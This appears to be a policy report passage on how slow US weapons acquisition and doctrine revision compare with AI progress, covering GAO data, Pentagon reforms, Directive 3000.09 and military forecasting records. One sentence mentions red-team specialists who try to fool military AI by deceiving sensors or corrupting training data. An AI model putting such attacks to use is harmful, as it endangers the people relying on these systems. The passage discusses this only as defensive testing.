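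These averages are measured from the official start of a programme, so they leave out much of the earlier work on the requirement. They also leave out 15 programmes whose dates are secret or not yet set. GAO expects the average to rise, because several programmes have postponed tests and reviews without changing their delivery dates.

The length of each step varies widely. Two weapons that Steckler describes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) show where the time can go:

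| Step | Fire Scout, a Navy drone helicopter | THAAD, a missile defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent request to contract | 2011 to 2012 | |
| Contract to first flight or test | 2012 to 2013 | 1992 to 1995 |
| First flight or test to service | 2013 to 2019 | 1995 to 2008 |

Most of the time passed after the first flight or test, while engineers were still developing both systems as well as testing them. Lockheed, which built THAAD, told Congress that the system's early test failures came from rushed development and poor quality control. The Navy decided to retire the Fire Scout in 2024, only five years after clearing it for use.

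GAO blames many delays on linear development, in which officials fix a weapon's requirements, cost and schedule before design begins. If threats or technology change during development, the weapon can meet its requirements and still be obsolete when it is delivered. GAO recommends the approach of leading companies, which release a product with just enough features to be useful and then improve it in repeated cycles.

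### An old processor in a new fighter

The F-22 fighter's computing hardware became outdated during acquisition, long before the current wave of AI. FlightGlobal's *Avionics snags add to reliability problems*, citing GAO, reported in 2004 that Intel was phasing out the i960MX, the main processor in the aircraft's electronics. The chip ran at 25 MHz, when the fastest desktop processors ran at almost 4 GHz. The Air Force declared the F-22 ready for combat in December 2005.

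Clock speed is only a rough guide to performance, but the Air Force already knew that the chip was too weak for the ground-attack upgrades it planned for after 2013. GAO noted in 2004 that the original plan had not included such an extensive ground-attack role. The Air Force expected to receive its first 155 aircraft with the old processor and was considering replacing that processor later.

The F-22's design stayed fixed partly because Congress had capped the programme's funding. *F-22 avionics designers rely on obsolescent electronics, but plan for future upgrades*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes a member of the F-22 team who planned to keep the same electronics until about 2004, for roughly the first 55 aircraft. Under the cap, the team member said, "being stable is good". Changing a processor usually means revising and retesting the software that runs on it.

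Old chips also cause problems for forces that don't need faster ones. Chip makers stop making products that no longer sell in large numbers, and military orders are usually small. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Problem of Outdated Avionics*, an Air Force official named Raggio said the issue was keeping a system working for the next three to five years, not "having the latest and greatest". Ryan, then the service's chief, said contractors willing to make out-of-date parts might charge "an arm and a leg".

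### How much AI changes during a delay

Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has recently grown 49% a year. If a programme chooses its chips at the start and delivers ten years later, the same money would at that rate buy about 54 times as much performance (1.49¹⁰). Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years, would give 32 times.

AI models change even faster. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest rate, they would grow about 100-fold over a two-year budget cycle.

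Shorter delays matter too. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its cloud for top-secret government work. The Pentagon now wants new models within 30 days of their public release. The table shows how much each measure would grow during such delays if current rates held.

| Delay | Example | Chip performance per dollar | AI time horizon |
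|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Pentagon's target for new AI models | 1.03 times | 1.2 times |
| 18 months | GPT-4's arrival in the top-secret cloud | 1.8 times | 32 times |
| 2 years | One budget cycle | 2.2 times | 100 times |
| 10 years | A typical long weapons programme | 54 times | |
| 12.4 years | Average that 17 major programmes expect | 140 times | |

The last column stops at two years because nobody can sensibly extend such a fast trend for a decade. Ten years would contain 33 doublings, which would lengthen a one-hour time horizon to more than a million years.

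### Why forces lose less than these figures suggest

A 100-fold increase in the time horizon doesn't make a force 100 times as effective. Steckler cites an official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets that Maven, a system that helps the US military find and select targets, could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of its war with Iran, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. If Maven could process 5,000 a day, something else limited the number of strikes, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions. Steckler adds that the US military struggled to achieve favourable strategic results with the bombing.

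Gains on the battlefield can also be large but impossible to repeat. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets in Ukraine from 10–20% to 70–80%. That is roughly a fivefold improvement, and the share cannot exceed 100%. The strikes are still not very precise.

Like robots and cars, small drones are limited by the computers they can carry. The top object-detection models perform about 30% worse on the kind of hardware a drone can carry than in the lab, and reasoning models take too long to make battlefield decisions. Extra sensors help a drone navigate without GPS, but they add weight and drain the battery.

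Most of a weapon consists of parts other than computers. Suppose an aircraft costs $100 million, including $10 million for computing. If computing became 54 times cheaper, the aircraft would still cost about $90 million. Spending the same $10 million on computing would buy 54 times as much, but it would not improve the airframe or engines. Other components improve much more slowly than computing. Explosives in wide military use, for example, are still less than twice as powerful by weight as TNT, which armies adopted in the early 1900s.

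Armed forces can also upgrade old weapons. The US Air Force is fitting new engines and radar to its B-52 bombers, the last of which Boeing built in 1962. An old hull or airframe is therefore less of a problem than electronics that engineers can't easily replace.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has issued several orders meant to shorten the cycle:

- **6 March 2025:** Defence secretary Pete Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred way to buy all software for weapons and business systems. Programmes that use it write shorter requirements, agree on the work with users, and release software in stages.
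- **7 November 2025:** Hegseth issued three memoranda on weapons buying, requirements and arms sales to allies, which Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists. The accompanying plan, the Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, abolishes the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the formal process for approving requirements. It also makes commercial products the default where the law allows, and favours equipment that arrives sooner even if it misses some requirements.
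- **9 January 2026:** The Department of War (2026) adopted an AI strategy that makes delivery of new models within 30 days a "primary procurement criterion". A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive rules that aren't set by law. Programme managers must also make sure that other companies can connect new components without help from the main contractor.

The November plan would also put related programmes under one executive, who could move money between them more freely. Steckler doubts that central control is enough. The F-35 fighter has had a joint programme office since 2001, but it has still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. He also warns that abolishing the requirements process could leave companies unsure what to build.

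Earlier reforms give little reason for confidence. Steckler quotes a 2011 US Army review, which found that decades of reform had led to "only minor improvements". GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) concludes that the costliest programmes have wasted billions of dollars since 1990 and often failed to deliver anything usable. Forecast International notes that the January plan is the Pentagon's third AI strategy in about four years.

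### Evidence for the remedies

Buying software separately makes sense because developers can update it without rebuilding the weapon. OCX, the new ground control system for GPS satellites, shows what can go wrong when developers don't work this way. GAO found in 2019 that they weren't acting on users' feedback, so unresolved problems were accumulating. In late 2025, after the programme had taken more than 13 years and cost $7 billion, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. This one failure of the old method doesn't prove that the new one is faster. GAO's annual assessment can't show whether programmes on the software pathway deliver sooner, because it leaves them out.

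The evidence is better for replaceable modules. According to the Naval Submarine League, the US Navy designed its BQQ-10 submarine sonar to receive new commercial hardware at regular intervals. The Navy can therefore run detection programs that need more and more computing power, and it doesn't have to find spare parts for obsolete machines. When the League described it, the sonar was on 44 submarines and the Navy planned to install it on the whole active fleet. The approach won't work equally well for every weapon, because a small drone has far less room and power for new computers than a submarine does.

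Most of the programmes GAO surveyed said they used or planned to use modular designs. This is weaker evidence than the sonar's record, because a design that looks modular on paper can still be hard to upgrade.

Commercial-style buying has had mixed results. SpektreWorks, a company with possibly as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for its LUCAS attack drone in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Copying much of the design from Iran's Shahed drone saved the company development work. In 2023 the Pentagon promised thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months through its Replicator initiative, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

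Officials told Steckler that bureaucracy was a major cause of Replicator's shortfall. The initiative had no budget of its own, so it had to use the services' existing funds and contracts. A committee from the services chose the aircraft. LUCAS and Replicator are only two cases, but they suggest that asking for speed achieves little if funding and contracts stay the same.

The middle tier of acquisition is a fast track meant to take no more than five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, meaning engineers had not yet shown it working in realistic conditions. Eight of those 18 are still on the fast track, and seven of the eight need further development before they can deliver anything usable. The F-15EX fighter, an updated version of a 1970s design, started with mature technology and reached full production within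 five years.

The newest AI model available can still be immature as part of a weapon. GAO has recommended that fast-track programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

### Eight barriers to military AI

Even a perfect purchasing system would leave other obstacles. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, wrote his August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. He drew on his own service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces, industry and universities. Using autonomous drones as his example, he identified eight barriers and considered how each would change if the United States fought a total war against an equal:

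| Barrier | Example | Expected effect of a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Vision-based navigation struggles in low visibility | More money and talent would help, but not with every problem |
| Culture | The Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, though some units left the drones behind | Resistance would fade once its costs became clear |
| Bureaucracy | Replicator depended on the services' existing contracts | Procedures would speed up |
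| Politics | Congress has repeatedly blocked the retirement of the Global Hawk drone | Most obstacles would fall early |
| Industry | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | The hardest shortages would remain |
| Testing | The Fire Scout needed six years of work after its first flight | Tests would speed up, but commanders would still need basic safety |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain put off an AI update because he was unsure about using it in combat | Fitting new systems into units would remain complex |
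| Oversight | Pilots have waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Commanders would probably keep control over the use of force |

Faster purchasing mainly reduces delays from bureaucracy and testing. It does little to train operators or change how forces fight. The Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test, about as long as it takes to field a major weapon, although the test needed no new technology.

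Steckler's study is useful for identifying possible delays, but it doesn't estimate how much time each barrier adds. Its evidence comes largely from individual cases and interviews. He acknowledges that autonomous drones are among the hardest applications and that software-only tools are simpler to build and spread. The rapid growth of Maven suggests that AI for sorting intelligence can spread much faster than AI for flying weapons.

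### Faster buying and weaker testing

In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its central testing office's staff by nearly 74% and the office's budget by 80%. In the November plan, the department argued that it needed fewer people managing tests and more people carrying them out. It promised better test ranges, more simulation and less duplication, and planned for the services to oversee the testing of most programmes. Two former heads of the testing office warned that the cuts could leave troops with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

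The January AI strategy goes further in favouring speed. It orders the Pentagon to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system does what people intend. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must remove when they slow experiments and fielding.

There are good historical arguments for both faster and more cautious acquisition. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, hundreds of Americans died because of delays in supplying mine-resistant vehicles. But in the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was complete, and engine problems destroyed more of the aircraft than enemy fire did. More recently, the Pentagon's Replicator programme bought Switchblade drones fairly quickly, but early tests of the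 drones had been too limited to prepare them for electronic jamming in Ukraine.

Cutting tests also saves less money than it might seem. Steckler cites RAND's estimate that testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. Halving testing would save about a tenth of an aircraft's development costs, before counting the cost of faults found later.

Ukraine has gone furthest in speeding up acquisition. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years on average before 2022 and now takes as little as two weeks. Many of its drones are so cheap that soldiers stop using those that fail. But Ukraine still relies mainly on human pilots to fly its drones, and it trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025. Complex aircraft took much longer to adopt. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters, the first arrived in August 2024,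 and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

Steckler would let troops test cheap, simple drones in the field and reserve rigorous trials for expensive or highly autonomous ones. He also wants the Pentagon to employ specialists who try to fool its AI, for example by deceiving sensors or corrupting training data.

The amount of testing should vary because some systems can complete trials much faster than others. By the method Kalra and Paddock used for driverless cars, a force needs about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 uses. If the system's software changes every 30 days and each version needs new evidence, the force needs ten successful trials a day. Ukraine uses about 9,000 drones a day, so a type that made up 1% of them would complete 300 flights in under four days. An uncrewed fighter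 that flew twice a day would need five months, and monthly updates would have replaced its software about five times by then.

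## Military doctrine and the pace of AI

Doctrine is the set of official principles by which armed forces organise, train and fight. Officers study it, commanders plan with it and units practise it. A force that buys drones quickly but keeps its old doctrine may have no agreed way of using them.

### How the Pentagon writes and revises doctrine

American joint doctrine covers operations that involve more than one service, such as the Army and the Air Force. The rules for writing it are in the Joint Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025). After assessing the existing text, staff have a nominal 300 days to revise a publication:

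1. They circulate a plan of what will change. Other organisations have 28 days to comment, and staff have ten working days to respond before a meeting settles what remains.
2. A small team writes the new text, for which it has 90 days.
3. The services, the major commands and the National Guard Bureau comment on the draft.
4. A working group decides which comments to accept, usually by consensus. Each voting organisation has one vote, and serious disputes can go up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers.
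5. One senior officer approves the final version and another signs it.

Smaller changes nominally take 100 days, and urgent ones have a separate process. Staff can also issue a doctrine note, which temporarily fills a gap but has no official authority.

The Joint Staff bases doctrine on "extant capabilities", meaning what forces can already do. Since November 2025, writers have been able to describe expected developments in separate futures chapters.

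Actual intervals between doctrine revisions are longer than 300 days. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on choosing targets, 19 months after the previous update. A spokesperson described the work behind it as a multi-year process. The Army's cyber operations manual took longer. FCW's *Army looks to revise cyber operations doctrine* (2021) reports that the Army had last updated it in 2017 and was still finishing the next version in August 2021. OODA Loop's *The Army probably needs to update its cyber doctrine every 18 months* reports that a general, Stephen Fogarty, had told the Army's cyber school to revise it every 18 months.

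At METR's latest rate, AI time horizons would grow nearly sevenfold during a 300-day doctrine revision and almost 40-fold in 19 months. Doctrine has to change when forces can do something their current methods don't account for, not with every doubling, and different kinds of progress lead to that in different ways.

### Price, reliability and length of task

Lower prices let a force field more machines. At the prices given earlier, $10 million buys about 100 Switchblade drones or more than 10,000 of the cheap ones that Ukraine mostly uses. Planners then have to set doctrine for how many pilots, technicians and spare batteries each unit needs. If every drone needs its own pilot, a unit can't fly more of them at once unless it also trains more people. Planners can follow a steady price trend fairly easily, but they need to track the price of the whole drone, not just its computer.

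A rise in reliability changes what people can trust a machine to do. Suppose each drone has a probability p of reaching its target, and a commander wants a probability C that at least one gets through. The number of drones needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For C = 95%, this comes to 19 drones when p is 15% and 3 when p is 75%, the midpoints of the estimates for Ukrainian drones without and with AI-assisted navigation. Better navigation therefore saves about as much as a sixfold price cut. The formula holds only if drones fail independently, but a single jammer could stop all 19.

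Extra drones can make up for misses but not for attacks on the wrong people. If 1% of Ukraine's roughly 9,000 drones a day chose the wrong target by themselves, they would make about 90 wrongful attacks daily, and sending more drones would increase that number. A force can therefore accept a fairly unreliable drone if a person chooses the target, but it needs far better evidence before letting the drone choose. As with driverless cars, that evidence takes longer to gather as failures become rarer.

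Longer time horizons affect how much staff work officers can delegate to AI, such as summarising intelligence, drafting orders or comparing plans. Army doctrine writers already use AI in a modest way. One told Task & Purpose that he uses it as an editing tool, for example to rewrite a manual at a high-school reading level. A 27-hour horizon on METR's well-defined tasks doesn't mean a commander can delegate three days of planning without checking the result.

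Writing takes 90 of the 300 days in a doctrine revision. If AI did it in one day, the revision would still take 211 days unless the other steps also got faster.

### How quickly forces adapted in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine began with tanks and artillery but has increasingly become a drone war. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, reports an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties.

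Each side in the war in Ukraine keeps looking for ways to defeat the other's drones. Jamming breaks a drone's radio link to its pilot or its satellite navigation, and engineers have responded with software that can steer by camera. The best-documented change in speed is in Ukraine's approval of uncrewed systems, which used to take a year or more and now takes as little as two weeks. At two weeks each, Ukraine could approve about 21 designs, one after another, during one 300-day revision of American doctrine.

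The two-week approval figure leaves out the time soldiers need to notice a new measure and engineers need to design and build a counter. But troops may change their tactics or adjust a drone's software without waiting for approval. To measure the whole cycle, researchers would need the dates when each new jammer or drone appeared and when the other side first had an effective counter. The approval figure shows how much delay a government can remove when it is fighting for survival, though it is weaker evidence about what a government can do in peacetime.

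The Pentagon has started to copy some of this speed. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a 28 September 2026 order on counter-drone weapons. Under the order, legal reviews should take no more than ten days once officials have the information they need, and a service can't repeat a safety review unless something has changed. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which requires trained people and the right permissions.

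Two days later, defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to provide robotic and autonomous systems to the whole military. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times. The command is still being set up. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that guidance with deadlines for this work came two months after the announcement.

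Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority* reports that the Army is also replacing its usual multiyear doctrine cycle with repeated updates based on experience. Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine office, said that most efforts over the previous year had gone into fielding drones and learning to use them. The Army is therefore writing the doctrine after its troops have used the equipment.

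### Directive 3000.09

Some military rules have to last through many generations of technology. The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012, two months after AlexNet won its image-recognition contest. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The central requirement in both versions is that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

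The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human action. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Exceptions include supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

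The directive has lasted partly because it regulates what people do and doesn't depend on any particular technology. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which is a stricter standard than the directive sets.

Better AI can weaken a directive that requires "appropriate" human judgement, even if its wording stays the same. According to one official, the Maven targeting system can process 5,000 targets a day. Checking each one for ten minutes would take about 830 hours of work a day, or 104 eight-hour shifts. If AI found ten times as many targets and the number of staff stayed the same, they would have one minute for each. The directive sets no minimum time, and whether one minute is enough depends on the target.

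Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than replace them.

In June 2026 President Trump told the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Early that month, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. The deadline fell in early September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced an updated policy since.

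The futures chapter of the targeting doctrine approved in April describes a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to NDTV, the chapter says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems. It also says that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Because the chapter is about the future, it doesn't authorize the use of such systems now.

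### When to write new doctrine

People who want doctrine written before a capability arrives argue that retraining a force takes time. Officers who will command battalions in ten years are in training now, and military schools need something to teach them. If doctrine writers wait until a system is in service, troops may spend years using it in old ways. Planners also already rely on guesses about the future, because they have to choose weapons long before delivery.

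The 1990s show the risk of expecting too much from new military technology. In Defense News' *Putting the digital revolution in context* (2021), Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, recalls the popular claim that computers and precision weapons had begun a "revolution in military affairs". Some supporters wanted to take combat units out of normal service to test new technology. The idea influenced the decision to invade Iraq in 2003 with a small force. It also led people to expect NATO's air power to easily intimidate Serbian forces in Kosovo in 1999. But pilots who stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences couldn't easily find small groups of soldiers through cloud. O'Hanlon argues that basic physics should have exposed the problem beforehand.

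Others would wait for proven reliability, because a system that does well on benchmarks can fail in the field. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of a hospital tool that did much worse in use than in validation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns slow the spread of AI wherever mistakes could do serious harm, which includes weapons. But an enemy may not wait. Hegseth's order treats delay as a risk because a counter-drone system can't protect anyone until it is approved. Waiting makes more sense for systems whose failure could kill the wrong people than for those that only watch or warn.

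Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They argue that people who identify such a bottleneck should then ask whether testing can become faster and more efficient.

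The argument wasn't made about armed forces, but it fits the 211 days that would remain in a doctrine revision after AI had written the draft. Lawyers and the services use some of those days to catch dangerous mistakes, and others may be spent waiting for replies. The Ukrainian approvals partly support the argument, because the main delay was administrative. But they also show that an organisation can speed up. Ukraine cut the approval time at least 26-fold in a few years, so a forecast that assumed a constant bureaucratic delay would have been badly wrong.

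### The record of military technology forecasts

Whether to write doctrine early depends partly on how well anyone can predict military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked predictions for 2020 made in the 1990s. They took 81 statements from five sources, including a report by an Army project, a magazine article and a military adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. A prediction counted as fully correct if any developed country had tested and qualified a working system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. Judges could also give partial credit.

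The average score was 0.76 out of 1, but it varied a lot by subject:

| Kind of technology | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sensors and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons fired at visible targets | 0.50 |

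The three information technologies at the top averaged 0.87 and the four physical ones 0.65, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. An older study that Kott and Perconti cite found the same pattern in predictions made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half of the others. The study attributed this to the steady trends in cost and capability that computing had already shown, which made it easier to predict.

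This result gives some support to preparing early for AI that sorts intelligence or helps commanders plan, but less to planning around a particular robot or weapon. The test was also generous, because it counted a technology that existed even if it was unreliable or troops didn't know how to use it. In another study, which required the predicted date to be roughly right, only 14% of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Kott and Perconti also didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone having forecast them, which they regard as a profound limitation.

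O'Hanlon's own forecasts show what such a count might have found. In a book published in 2000, he divided military technology into 29 fields and predicted revolutionary change by 2020 in only two, computer hardware and software. In *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, O'Hanlon (2018) thought he had been right about computers but should have added robotics, since the Pentagon by then had some 20,000 uncrewed vehicles. The 2000 book supplied 33 of the forecasts that Kott and Perconti collected, more than any other source, so its record doesn't independently confirm the 0.76 average.

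For 2020 to 2040, O'Hanlon expected computers and robotics to keep changing fastest, joined by AI and big data. He expected most sensors and major vehicles to improve only moderately. By "high" progress he meant an improvement of roughly 50–100% over the 20 years, or 2–3.5% a year. A quantity following Moore's law would grow about 1,000-fold over the same period. A single forecast for "military technology" would therefore combine parts of a weapon that barely change with parts that change greatly.

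In 2016 Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the United States might be about a decade from being able to build a robot that decided whom to kill, though it had no plans to do so. Ten years later the Pentagon's targeting doctrine raised the possibility of completely autonomous systems.

O'Hanlon found it hardest to predict how military organisations would respond. American forces used drones inventively in Iraq and Afghanistan. They did much worse with computers, because they built systems that enemies could attack through software, a danger he had underestimated. A force that had based its doctrine on his 2000 forecast would have expected faster computers but might have been unprepared for cyberattacks on them.
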